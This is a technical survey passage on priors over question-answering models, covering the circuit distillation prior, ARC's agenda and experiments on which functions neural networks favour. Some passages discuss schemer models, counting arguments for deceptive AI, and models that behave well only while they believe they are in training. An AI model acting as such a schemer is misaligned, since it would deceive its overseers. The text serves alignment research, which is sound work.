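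A speed prior may also predict some parts of the world poorly. The Standard Model of particle physics fits on a page, but quantum systems are hard to simulate, and Hubinger saw no sign that physical processes use the available shortcuts. But evolution selected brains partly for energy efficiency, so a speed prior might predict people and animals well. He also cited double descent, a pattern in how a network's errors change with its size, as evidence that the smallest network that fits the data generalises badly. On balance, he thought that favouring speed would probably make systems safer but might make them perform worse.

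### The circuit distillation prior

One way to limit that drawback is to apply the circuit prior only to the answerer and train the predictor under an ordinary preference for simplicity. Hubinger and a co-author proposed this in March 2022 as the circuit distillation prior, an attempt to repair the penalty on answerers that work with many predictors.

The 2021 version of that penalty can be exploited with fewer gates than memorising the whole predictor would take. In effect, the penalty rewards an answerer according to the size of the smallest predictor it works with. A simulator can therefore memorise only the size of its predictor and output nonsense when attached to anything smaller. This takes a handful of gates and earns the full reward, because the smallest predictor the simulator works with is then as large as the real one.

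The new prior asks a different question. Take an answerer f, draw a predictor M′ at random from the circuit prior, and keep it only if f still answers every training question correctly when attached to it. How likely is it that M′ is the real predictor M? The translator should do well on this test, because its answers depend on the details of M. Among answerers that fit the data and pass a consistency check, the prior is

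p*(f) = p(f) × P(M′ = M | f answers correctly with M′).

All other answerers get a weight of zero.

To compare the two answerers, write c for circuit size and, as a simplification, let each extra gate halve the weight, so that p = 2^(−c). The real predictor always passes the test, so the conditional probability is 2^(−c(M)) divided by the probability that a random predictor passes. The smallest predictor that passes contributes most of the latter. If it has m(f) gates, the probability of passing is roughly 2^(−m(f)). Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives a total cost of

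c*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − m(f),

and the answerer with the lower cost wins. The last two terms measure how much of the predictor remains unexplained once we know that the answerer works with it.

The translator, f+, does almost no inference, so the answers must already be in the parts of the predictor it reads. This suggests that it needs the full predictor, so m(f+) = c(M) and the translator's total is just c(f+). The simulator, f−, receives the footage and actions directly and needs the predictor only for its model of the person, H. So m(f−) = c(H), and the simulator's total also includes the rest of the predictor, c(M−H) = c(M) − c(H).

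Under an ordinary circuit prior, the translator wins if c(f+) < c(f−). Under the distillation prior, it wins if

c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the translator has 10^7 gates and the simulator 10^6.

| Prior | Non-human part of the predictor | Translator's cost | Simulator's cost | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit prior | Any size | 10^7 | 10^6 | Simulator |
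| Distillation prior | 10^9 | 10^7 | 1.001 × 10^9 | Translator |
| Distillation prior | 10^6 | 10^7 | 2 × 10^6 | Simulator |

The translator needs fewer gates than the simulator once the non-human part of the predictor has more than nine million gates. If that part has a billion gates, the translator appears to need 991 million fewer than the simulator.

But the real margin may be far smaller, because a fake predictor could pass the translator's test. The fake contains the model of the person, runs the simulator's inference on it, and writes the person's conclusions where the translator reads the facts. The person is right on the training questions, so the translator answers them correctly. If writing the conclusions in the predictor's format takes ten million gates, as many as reading them, the fake needs only 1.1 × 10^7 gates besides the model of the person, compared with a billion in the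 real predictor. The translator, like the simulator, then doesn't explain most of the predictor, and its total rises to 9.99 × 10^8 gates. It still wins, but by only two million gates. If the writing takes fewer than eight million gates, the simulator wins. In the other case the fake makes no difference, because it is larger than the predictor it replaces.

The proposers noticed this loophole and argued that it does little harm. The loophole requires the translator to be smaller than the predictor. Because the translator reuses the predictor's inference, they expected a simulator that answers equally well to need about as many gates as the predictor. If so, the translator is already smaller than the simulator, and even an ordinary circuit prior selects it. They were again assuming that the training questions are hard. In the example above, a million gates are enough for the simulator only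 because the person's inferences are easy.

The new prior handles the tricks that defeated the old one. If the simulator memorises only the size of its predictor, there are still about 2^(c(M)) circuits of that size, so the size explains almost nothing. If it checks the predictor gate by gate, each check adds one gate to the simulator and one to the smallest predictor that passes. These additions cancel, leaving the simulator with a small overhead.

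A cleverer check might inspect a few parts of the predictor in a way that determines all the others. It would have to be a small circuit to gain anything, but it could not be a short program. If it were, "the smallest predictor that passes this check" would be a shorter description of the predictor than the one training found, which is impossible if training really found the shortest. The proposers couldn't rule out a check that meets both conditions. If one exists, the translator's bonus shrinks from the size of the predictor's non-human part to the size of the check.

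The case for this prior is that it improves the translator's position, perhaps by a lot. Nobody has shown that the improvement is large enough for any actual predictor. Showing this would require estimates of the sizes of the translator, the simulator and the non-human part of the predictor. The proposal also leaves open how to implement the prior. Implementing it would require measuring, for each answerer under consideration, how hard it is to reconstruct, or "distil", a predictor from the requirement that the answerer works with it.

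### What the Alignment Research Center does now

In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a worst-case solution, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Center no longer works on penalties for question-answerers. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, reports that it has changed its agenda, and *Competing with sampling* dates the latest change of direction to 2025. The Center now aims to understand a network's outputs from its weights better than one could by running the network on random inputs.

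The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes how this might make AI systems safe. Researchers would watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. They would use these records to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test, and then train it to lower the estimate. The plan does not include a prior over answerers. The closest ingredient is an optional method for detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, for example because someone tampered with the camera. ARC has mostly put work on this method on hold because nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture.

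Christiano has since returned to run the organisation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain how a network behaves in training, use the explanations to predict how it will generalise, and then define a better training objective. For instance, if researchers understood why a model gives true answers in training, they could predict that it will stop when it no longer believes it is in training. He gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10% chance of success before AI makes the Center's work obsolete. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

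Some of the old problems remain. The finished weights might be too obfuscated to interpret, which is one reason for watching the whole of training. There is also still a trade-off between program length and running time. The game-playing network AlphaZero has a very short description, consisting of the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed, but producing the network from that description takes an enormous amount of computation. The Center tentatively suggests describing such a network by a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, which would avoid choosing a single exchange rate between length and time.

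The plan also relies on a preference for simple facts. One objection in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former researcher at the Center, is that a simplicity prior doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming, and that the Center would need a prior that does. Christiano replied in 2026 that the Center now wants to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about its data as given, the simpler the better. For example, a tiny fraction of a model's parameters can represent the simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the Center could not just assume it under a preference for simple facts. Christiano expects to be able to test this part of the plan quickly, but only after the Center can explain networks that work in purely computational settings, such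 as a Python interpreter.

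## What kind of simplicity trained neural networks prefer, 2018 to 2026

Developers fix a neural network's structure, and gradient descent adjusts its weights. This process doesn't involve choosing a program or a circuit, but the arguments about direct translators and human simulators depend on the assumption that training favours the solution with the shortest program or the fewest gates. Since 2018 researchers have measured which functions training favours, and in 2024 they began to dispute whether a prior based on program length or gate count describes it at all.

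### The 2024 objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, disputed an argument for expecting schemers. According to that argument, most models that do well in training are schemers, because a schemer can have almost any goal while a well-behaved model needs a particular one. Belrose and Pope replied that the same kind of counting would show that networks never generalise, because far more functions match the training data and go wrong elsewhere than match it and follow the underlying rule. Yet trained networks often find the rule.

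Hubinger replied that one should count programs rather than functions. A given straight line is a single function, but a great many programs compute it, because padding the shortest one with comments or other unused code produces more of them. A program that memorises the data needs more of its bits to do so, which leaves less room for padding and so allows fewer versions.

One of the essay's authors objected that this has nothing to do with neural networks. Deep learning adjusts the parameters of a single arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time stay the same, so it never compares programs or circuits of different lengths. On this view, Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and circuit priors are all irrelevant, and the relevant evidence is in the experimental literature on networks. Belrose also wrote that she did not have Solomonoff's prior in mind when she talked about simplicity.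 Carlsmith had already complained that discussions of the topic are often vague about both what simplicity means and how gradient descent selects for it.

Hubinger answered that one can easily restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size. Suppose, for example, that every program has exactly 1,000 bits and the machine ignores any bits after the instructions it needs. A function with a 100-bit program then has at least 2^900 1,000-bit programs, one for each way of filling the ignored bits. A function that needs 400 bits has about 2^600. A random 1,000-bit string therefore computes the first function with probability about 2^(−100) and the second with probability about 2^(−400), which are the weights an ordinary program prior gives them.

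The same reasoning applies to circuits. In a random 1,000-gate circuit, a function that needs only ten gates leaves the other 990 free to do anything, so functions with small circuits come up more often even though every circuit has the same size. All these circuits take equally long to run, so a fast solution has an advantage only if it also leaves more gates free.

For neural networks, the corresponding claim is that simple functions leave more of the weights free to vary, and so take up a larger share of all possible weight settings. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weight settings directly, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it. He had once thought an alternative, the circuit prior, might rule out deceptive models, but by 2024 he no longer did.

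### Which functions random weights produce

One can count weight settings by experiment if the network is small enough. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). The 128 possible inputs allow 2^128 functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and recorded how often each function appeared.

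A few functions appeared again and again in the sample, whereas none would be expected to appear twice if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(r × 128 ln 2), or about 1.1% for the most common one. If the same formula holds for all 2^128 functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can show only about ten of those orders directly.

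To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and compressed it. The Lempel-Ziv method reads the string from one end and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred before. The complexity K is the average number of pieces for the string and its reverse, multiplied by log2 128, or 7. All the common functions had low complexity, in line with a bound from the theory of description length:

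P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function f.

The bound holds because a likely function f has a short program. The program describes the network and how its weights are drawn, which takes few bits, and then picks f out of the resulting functions with about log2(1/P(f)) more bits. But some functions with short programs never appear, because computing them takes more gates than building the whole network would.

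Valle Pérez and colleagues tried other measures of complexity. One is the number of operations in a minimised OR of ANDs, the closest they came to a gate count. Another, the critical sample ratio, is the share of inputs where changing a single bit can change the output. A third is based on how often such a change alters the output. All of them correlated with probability, but they can give very different results for the same function. The table applies the definitions to two functions on seven bits.

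| Measure | Copy the last bit | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Two-input gates, any type | 0 | 6 |
| ANDs and ORs in the OR of ANDs | 0 | 447 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 21 | 91 |
| Critical sample ratio | 100% | 100% |
| Single-bit changes that alter the output | 14% | 100% |

A random list of 128 outputs typically has a Lempel-Ziv complexity well over 100, so parity scores closer to a random list than to copying a bit on this measure, even though parity has a short program and a tiny circuit. The critical sample ratio is the same for parity and copying. A correlation between probability and compressed output length is therefore weak evidence that networks favour short programs, and weaker evidence that they favour small circuits. Valle Pérez and colleagues left open which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

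### Does gradient descent choose the same functions?

Nobody trains a network by drawing random weights until some of them fit. Gradient descent could have preferences of its own that override those of random weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing the two. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the usual version, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.)

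In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned from 10,000 training images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Mingard and colleagues treated each possible set of labels for 100 test images as one function, so about 10^30 functions were compatible with perfect training accuracy. They trained the network a million times from different random starting weights. They also drew a million functions from the distribution that random weights would give after discarding every setting that misclassified any training image. Since almost no random setting classifies all the training images correctly, they approximated this distribution with the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

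The two samples largely agreed. The 913 functions that appeared in both made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each sample, and a function's probabilities in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for images of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent. They concluded that most of the preference exists before training starts, and that the choice of optimiser makes a smaller difference.

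The complexity measure here was a version of the critical sample ratio for images. It counts the test images that have a nearby point the network labels differently, so it measures how close the images lie to the network's decision boundary, which is quite different from program length.

The definition of a function matters even more for the vault. These experiments treat two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to 100 test images, which come from the same source as the training images. A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers on all such inputs, so this method would count them as one function. It can explain why a network generalises to new questions of the same kind, but it can't show which answerer the network has learned.

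### Weakening the preference

Simplicity and success might be correlated because of some other property of networks. Testing this requires changing the preference for simplicity and seeing whether generalisation changes too. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. When the random weights of a tanh network have a wider spread, small differences in the input grow from layer to layer, and the network produces complicated functions more often.

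They used seven input bits again, with ten layers of 40 units. The networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got them all right, and were tested on the other 64. With a spread of 1, a tanh network behaved much like a ReLU network and did well on simple targets. With a spread of 8, it did significantly worse on them. Both did badly on very complex targets. The network with a spread of 1 usually settled on a function simpler than the target, and the one with a spread of 8 on a function more complex than the target.

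The second network still strongly preferred simple functions. Its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), and the functions at K = 120 are together about a million times as probable as those at K = 20.

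When every level of complexity has about the same total weight, the training data can determine which level is favoured. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, as in the proof of the Occam bound. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the measured weight of each level of complexity. For several targets and amounts of data, the result predicted fairly accurately how complex the functions found by gradient descent would be.

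The match with 2^(−K) is the best evidence that networks have something like a program prior, but K is again Lempel-Ziv complexity, measured on functions with only 128 inputs. For realistic data the evidence is less direct. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small colour photographs. Wider spreads of initial weights and more layers increased the errors, as the theory suggests. They couldn't make the preference for simplicity much stronger than in ordinary networks, so they couldn't test the effect of a stronger preference. They also thought much of the recent progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences other than simplicity.

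### A matter of components

Changing a network's activation function from ReLU to tanh changes its preference for simplicity, so that preference can't be a property of neural networks in general. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues tested many components in the same way in *Neural Redshift* (2024). They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern.

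Besides Lempel-Ziv compression, they used two measures that treat the pattern as a sum of simple waves or polynomials. For waves, the complexity is the average frequency, weighted by the strength f(k) of each frequency k:

C = Σ k f(k) / Σ f(k).

A fine ripple has higher complexity than a gentle slope. The three measures agreed closely on the random networks tested, but frequency is also different from program length, since a program that computes sin(1000x) is hardly longer than one that computes sin(x).

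ReLU networks almost always produced simple patterns, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, stopped it rising with weight size. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention layers do, raised complexity, but layer width had no effect. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine several of these components, and with random weights they too produced sequences of low complexity.

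Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it generalised too poorly to be useful in practice. This is good evidence that gradient descent does not supply such a preference by itself.

Networks that favour more complex functions can do better than those with a strong preference for simplicity on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a learning procedure to design the units for each task. For image classification it produced units nearly identical to ReLU, but for several other tasks it found units that favour more complex functions and perform better. The team concluded that "complexity" alone is too crude a description of what a network prefers. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image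 Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the benefit of the bias also varies between types of image task. It notes that older measures of the bias depended on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes one based on frequency.

So a developer who chooses an architecture also chooses a prior, usually without knowing exactly which one. Anyone arguing that "networks prefer the simpler answerer" has to specify the network and the measure of simplicity.

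### Grokking and the size of the weights

Random weights can't explain why a network sometimes changes its solution long after it fits the data. Suppose a small transformer learns addition modulo 113 from some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets every training pair right but fails on most of the others, so it has evidently memorised the training pairs. If training continues, the network may later switch to the general rule, and its accuracy on new pairs rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this switch grokking.

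Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attributed grokking to weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. By "circuit" they meant a part of the network that carries out some procedure, not a set of logic gates. One circuit memorises the training examples and another applies the rule, and both can contribute to the same answer. The more efficient circuit gives the correct answer the same confidence with smaller weights overall (a smaller parameter norm). The rule takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first. Weight decay then gradually makes the network rely more on whichever circuit is more efficient.

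A network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but the weights it needs to implement the rule stay the same size. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the squared weights must sum to 500 to implement the rule and to 0.25 per example to memorise. The rule then requires a smaller sum than memorising once there are more than 2,000 examples.

Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two effects that nobody had reported. First, a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if it trains further on a dataset well below the critical size. Second, near the critical size, the two parts should be about equally efficient, and a network may reach only partial accuracy on new pairs. They observed both effects and named the first ungrokking. These successful predictions are better evidence for the account than its fit to grokking, which was already known.

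But they don't show that parameter norm, rather than program length or circuit size, is the measure that matters. A lookup table's program length and circuit size also grow with the number of examples, so we would expect a crossover somewhere under a program prior or a circuit prior too. The three measures don't always change together. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weight going into a unit by 10 and divide the weight coming out by 10 without changing the function. If both weights started at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to about 100, while the function's shortest program and smallest circuit stay the same.

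The crossover also doesn't help to choose between the direct translator and the human simulator. Neither stores examples, so there is no obvious reason why adding more ordinary labels would make weight decay switch from favouring one to favouring the other.

### Double descent

Networks with small weights may generalise well, but experiments on double descent suggest that small networks often generalise worse than very large ones. As a network grows, its errors on new data first fall, because it can capture more of the pattern, and then rise as it begins to overfit. They peak around the size at which the network can barely fit all the training data, then fall again, often to a lower level than before. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports a case in which the best model had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that fitted the data.

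*Musings on the Speed Prior* cited this pattern as evidence against speed priors, because larger networks need more computation and so the fastest network that fits the data is the one at the peak. A commenter objected that these experiments vary a network's width but not its depth. Widening a layer adds units that run in parallel, so the number of sequential steps stays the same and the speed on parallel hardware barely changes. Hubinger had conceded part of this in the post, noting that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth may do little harm.

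The objection works as a defence of priors that penalise depth or sequential time, but not of a prior that counts gates. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of connections between them, and each connection takes gates to compute.

A different defence of a circuit prior is that the size of a network and the size of the smallest circuit for its function are separate quantities. A large network can compute a very simple function, and Teney and colleagues found that extra width does not make the functions of random networks more complex. A small network can also need many gates, because multiplying by a weight with many digits takes far more gates than multiplying by 1, while a weight of 0 takes none. A network that is barely large enough to fit the data may need finely tuned weights with many digits.

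The smallest network should do badly because hardly any of its weight settings fit the data, so a preference among settings can make little difference to the result. A larger network has many settings that fit, and those for simple functions can outnumber the rest. Hubinger suggested in the 2024 debate that larger networks are therefore more biased towards simplicity, since they also include algorithms that need more computation. Double descent is thus strong evidence against shrinking a network until it barely fits the data, but weak evidence about whether the function with the smallest circuit generalises.

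### Counting the settings that work equally well

If a large share of weight settings is what makes a function likely, then the natural measure of simplicity is a volume. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this exact. Take a setting of the weights that fits the data as well as possible, and let V(δ) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is worse by less than δ. As δ shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

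V(δ) ∝ δ^λ.

The number λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, a region with average loss L has, after n examples, a total cost of about

nL + λ log n,

and the learner favours the region with the lowest cost. The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a penalty for complexity, and it matters most when two solutions fit the data equally well.

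In the simplest models, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best setting in every direction. With d parameters, the settings whose loss is within δ of the minimum then form a ball with radius proportional to √δ, so the volume is proportional to δ^(d/2) and λ is d/2. Complexity in these models is a count of the parameters that affect the loss, each of which adds one half to λ, while idle parameters add nothing. In neural networks, though, the loss can be much flatter in some directions. If it rises with the fourth power of a weight, that weight adds only a quarter.

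A learner gets such penalties by averaging over all the settings of a model, instead of judging the model by its best setting. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam’s razor guides human decision-making*, tested whether people do something similar. They showed 202 participants ten noisy dots at a time and asked which of two shapes had produced them. People leaned towards the simpler shape, much as the theory predicts. This preference persisted even when it made their answers worse, but in certain artificial networks it did not.

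Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, connected the learning coefficient to programs. They gave a universal Turing machine some chance of misreading each symbol of its program. This turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space, where ordinary programs are the points with no chance of error. One can then ask how quickly the machine's predictions get worse as it starts to misread a program.

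Suppose the machine misreads one particular bit with a small probability ε, and any misreading makes the answer wrong. The probability of a wrong answer is then proportional to ε. If the loss grows with the square of that probability, the loss is proportional to ε², and the bit adds one half to λ. If the program instead runs its calculation three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong only when at least two runs fail, which has a probability of about 3ε². The loss is then proportional to ε⁴, and the bit adds only a quarter to λ.

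This can reverse the ranking by length. A program of 1,000 bits, all of which matter, has a λ of 500. Adding the vote might take another 100 bits that the vote itself doesn't protect, so the new program would have a λ of 1,000 × 1/4 + 100 × 1/2 = 300. The new program is longer and takes about three times as long to run, so a program prior and a speed prior both rank it below the original, but a Bayesian learner in this setting would prefer it.

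The example also shows that such a learner can distinguish two programs that compute the same function. Experiments that identify networks by their outputs do not detect this difference. The difference could matter for the two answerers, but using it would require estimating the learning coefficient of each. Neither a short description nor a small circuit guarantees a low coefficient.

It is also unclear how far the theory describes ordinary training, because it applies to Bayesian learning and researchers don't fully understand how that relates to gradient descent in large networks. They also don't know whether training favours solutions that correct their own errors. One possible sign that it does is that some transformers contain backup attention heads, which take over a job when the component that normally does it fails.

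### Putting description length into training

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, linked the learning coefficient back to description length. The minimum description length principle tells a learner to choose the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. They extended this principle to models such as neural networks, which violate the assumptions of the classical version. Across the Pythia family of language models, they found that estimates of the learning coefficient tracked how far one could compress the weights before performance suffered, in some cases almost linearly. So description length captures something about trained networks, if it means the length of a sufficiently accurate description of the weights rather than the length of the shortest program for the function.

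Researchers can also try to give a network the prior they want. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tried this for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They proved that transformers can imitate any program if their size and running time can grow without limit. From this they derived training objectives whose best solution, as size and running time grow, compresses any dataset as well as the shortest program does, to within a fixed number of bits. That number plays the same role as the length of the interpreter in the invariance theorem.

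Shaw and colleagues also constructed a version that works with gradient descent, which scores the weights using an adjustable mixture of bell curves. Weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to describe. On an algorithmic test task, a simple solution that generalised well scored best on this objective. But standard optimisers failed to find that solution when they trained transformers on the objective from random starting weights.

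## Learning a rule for every length or a circuit for one, 2022 to 2026

A looping program for parity works on inputs of any length, while a circuit accepts inputs of only one length. This difference suggests a test that studies of random weights and compressed outputs can't provide. Researchers train a network on short inputs and try it on longer ones. A network that has learned something like the program should keep working, while one that has learned something like a circuit fitted to the training lengths may fail. Researchers call success on the longer inputs length generalisation.

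Most of these experiments use transformers. At each layer of a transformer, a step called attention updates every position in a sequence with a weighted average of information from other positions. The same learned parameters apply however many positions there are, so a transformer can give an answer for inputs longer than those it was trained on, and the experiments test whether that answer is right.

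### One pass is a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer answering in a single pass can compute only functions in the class TC0, if the numbers inside it have about log n bits for an input of length n. These are the functions that circuits of threshold gates can compute with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length. A threshold gate adds up any number of inputs, with weights if needed, and returns 1 if the total is large enough. Roughly, the result holds because a layer mostly adds numbers, which threshold gates can do in a few levels, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input.

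Threshold gates can compute parity in two layers. For each k from 1 to n, let one gate return 1 if the input contains at least k ones. If the input contains m ones, the first m gates return 1 and the others return 0. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones gives 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even, and one last gate can check which. This takes 1,001 gates for a thousand bits. So the limit on depth can't explain why transformers have trouble with parity.

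It probably does rule out some other tasks. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that most theorists believe lie outside TC0: evaluating a nested true-or-false formula, and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

### Steps on the page

A transformer can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. After each token (a symbol or piece of a word), the whole network runs again, with the same weights, on the input and everything it has written so far. These repeated runs provide the loop that a single pass lacks, with the text serving as memory.

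How much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's power depends on the number of steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little. A number proportional to the input length is enough for any task that a finite-state machine can do in one pass, such as computing parity. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, a result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also attributes to them. With no limit on steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

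*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T steps of chain of thought are enough to evaluate any circuit of T gates, one gate per step. The weights in that construction depend on the input length, so the chain writes out a separate circuit for each length instead of running one program for all lengths. All these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal warned that training might not find them.

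### Short programs in the transformer's own language

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L is a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, and a program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one but can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

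This is a program prior in an unusual language. RASP-L has no loops, so it can't simulate a universal machine, and the invariance theorem doesn't limit how far its ranking by program length can differ from a universal machine's. For example, parity has a very short program on a Turing machine, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't find a very short one in RASP-L.

They trained transformers from random weights on inputs of every length up to a maximum, shifting the inputs so that training covered every position. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

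| Task | Training lengths | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Up to 50 | 100 | Nearly perfect |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Up to 10 | 60 | Median accuracy 50%, with 52 symbols to choose from |
| Copy a string without repeats | Up to 40 | 50 | Perfect |
| Sort numbers | Up to 35 | 50 | Strong |
| Copy a string of only two symbols | Various | 50 | Fails |
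| Add numbers, or find the parity | Various | At least 5 tokens longer | No better than chance |

Only the first four tasks have short RASP-L programs. Variety in the training data also mattered. Networks trained to count at a single length didn't generalise to other lengths at all, as one would expect if a shorter program works only for that length.

One of their experiments directly separates a program prior from a circuit prior. The task is to return the AND of 20 bits. In training, half the inputs were all 1s and the rest had a single 0 in the first 15 positions, so the last five bits were always 1. The smallest circuit that fits this data ignores those five bits and needs 14 gates, against 19 for the full AND. In the test, the single 0 was always among the last five bits. The smaller circuit would miss it and be right on only half the inputs, but the transformer was right on all of them.

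In RASP-L, "look for a 0 anywhere" takes one line, and a program that skipped five positions would take more. This is encouraging for the direct translator, since the smallest circuit, by contrast, would leave out the gates for places where the diamond had never been. But this is only one simple task, and Zhou and colleagues note that plain feed-forward networks don't behave this way.

The conjecture has weaknesses. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably infeasible, so Zhou and colleagues judged by hand which tasks have short programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn, which is that a large network with random weights starts as a chaotic mix of many computations.

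### How to tell what a network learned about parity

Suppose a transformer trained on up to 50 bits had learned to count the 1s and look up whether the count is odd. A random 55-bit input has about 27 1s, a count common in training, so the network would get nearly all such inputs right. Chance accuracy on inputs five bits longer than the training maximum therefore rules this solution out.

A likely reason for the failure is that attention computes averages. The average of the bits is the share of 1s, and the same share can mean odd parity at one length and even parity at another. If half the bits are 1s, a 50-bit input has 25 ones, which is odd, but a 52-bit input has 26, which is even. A network that works from the share therefore needs a new rule for every length, much like a family of unrelated circuits. Some transformers can't even fit the training data for parity once the inputs are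 long enough.

The results change when the network writes its steps on a scratchpad. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each bit, so 00110 becomes a0 b0 c1 d1 e0. The network first writes "+", meaning that the number of 1s so far is even. Then, for each 1 in the input, it writes that bit's letter and the new parity, which gives "+ c − d +". At each step, it only has to find the next 1 or flip the last sign. The signs + and − correspond to the two states of the Turing machine for parity, which the network records as it goes.

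Some networks trained to write out each step of the parity calculation on up to 30 bits did so perfectly at 50 bits, as did all those trained on up to 40. This is good evidence that they learned a rule, at least over that modest increase in length, because every step had to be right, whereas a guess at the parity alone is right half the time. Addition improved in a similar way when the digits had position labels and were in reverse order, so that each carry depended on the digit just written. Most networks trained on slightly more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum.

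But not every scratchpad helps. Zhou and colleagues made the most-frequent-symbol task harder by adding one that itself needs a complicated program. Kraus and colleagues found that an ordinary chain of thought for parity failed on longer inputs. A different format worked, in which the network alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more token than there are 1s, and the last token is the answer. For 1101 it writes even, odd, even, odd. The network has to compare two counts but never has to look up a position. Networks trained with this format on lengths up to 30 generalised well to 60. These results come from the best three of seven runs, chosen partly by their performance on longer inputs, so they show that training can find the rule but don't establish that it usually does.

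### From a conjecture to a theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced judgements about short programs with proofs in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Programs in their language, a version of C-RASP, can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and compare these counts, and look at nearby positions.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs of length up to n/2 and chooses a transformer that fits them with a near-minimal complexity score. The score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers and the size of the weights, and it penalises attention that depends on the distance between positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target function, then for every large enough n the chosen transformer is correct on inputs of length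 up to n.

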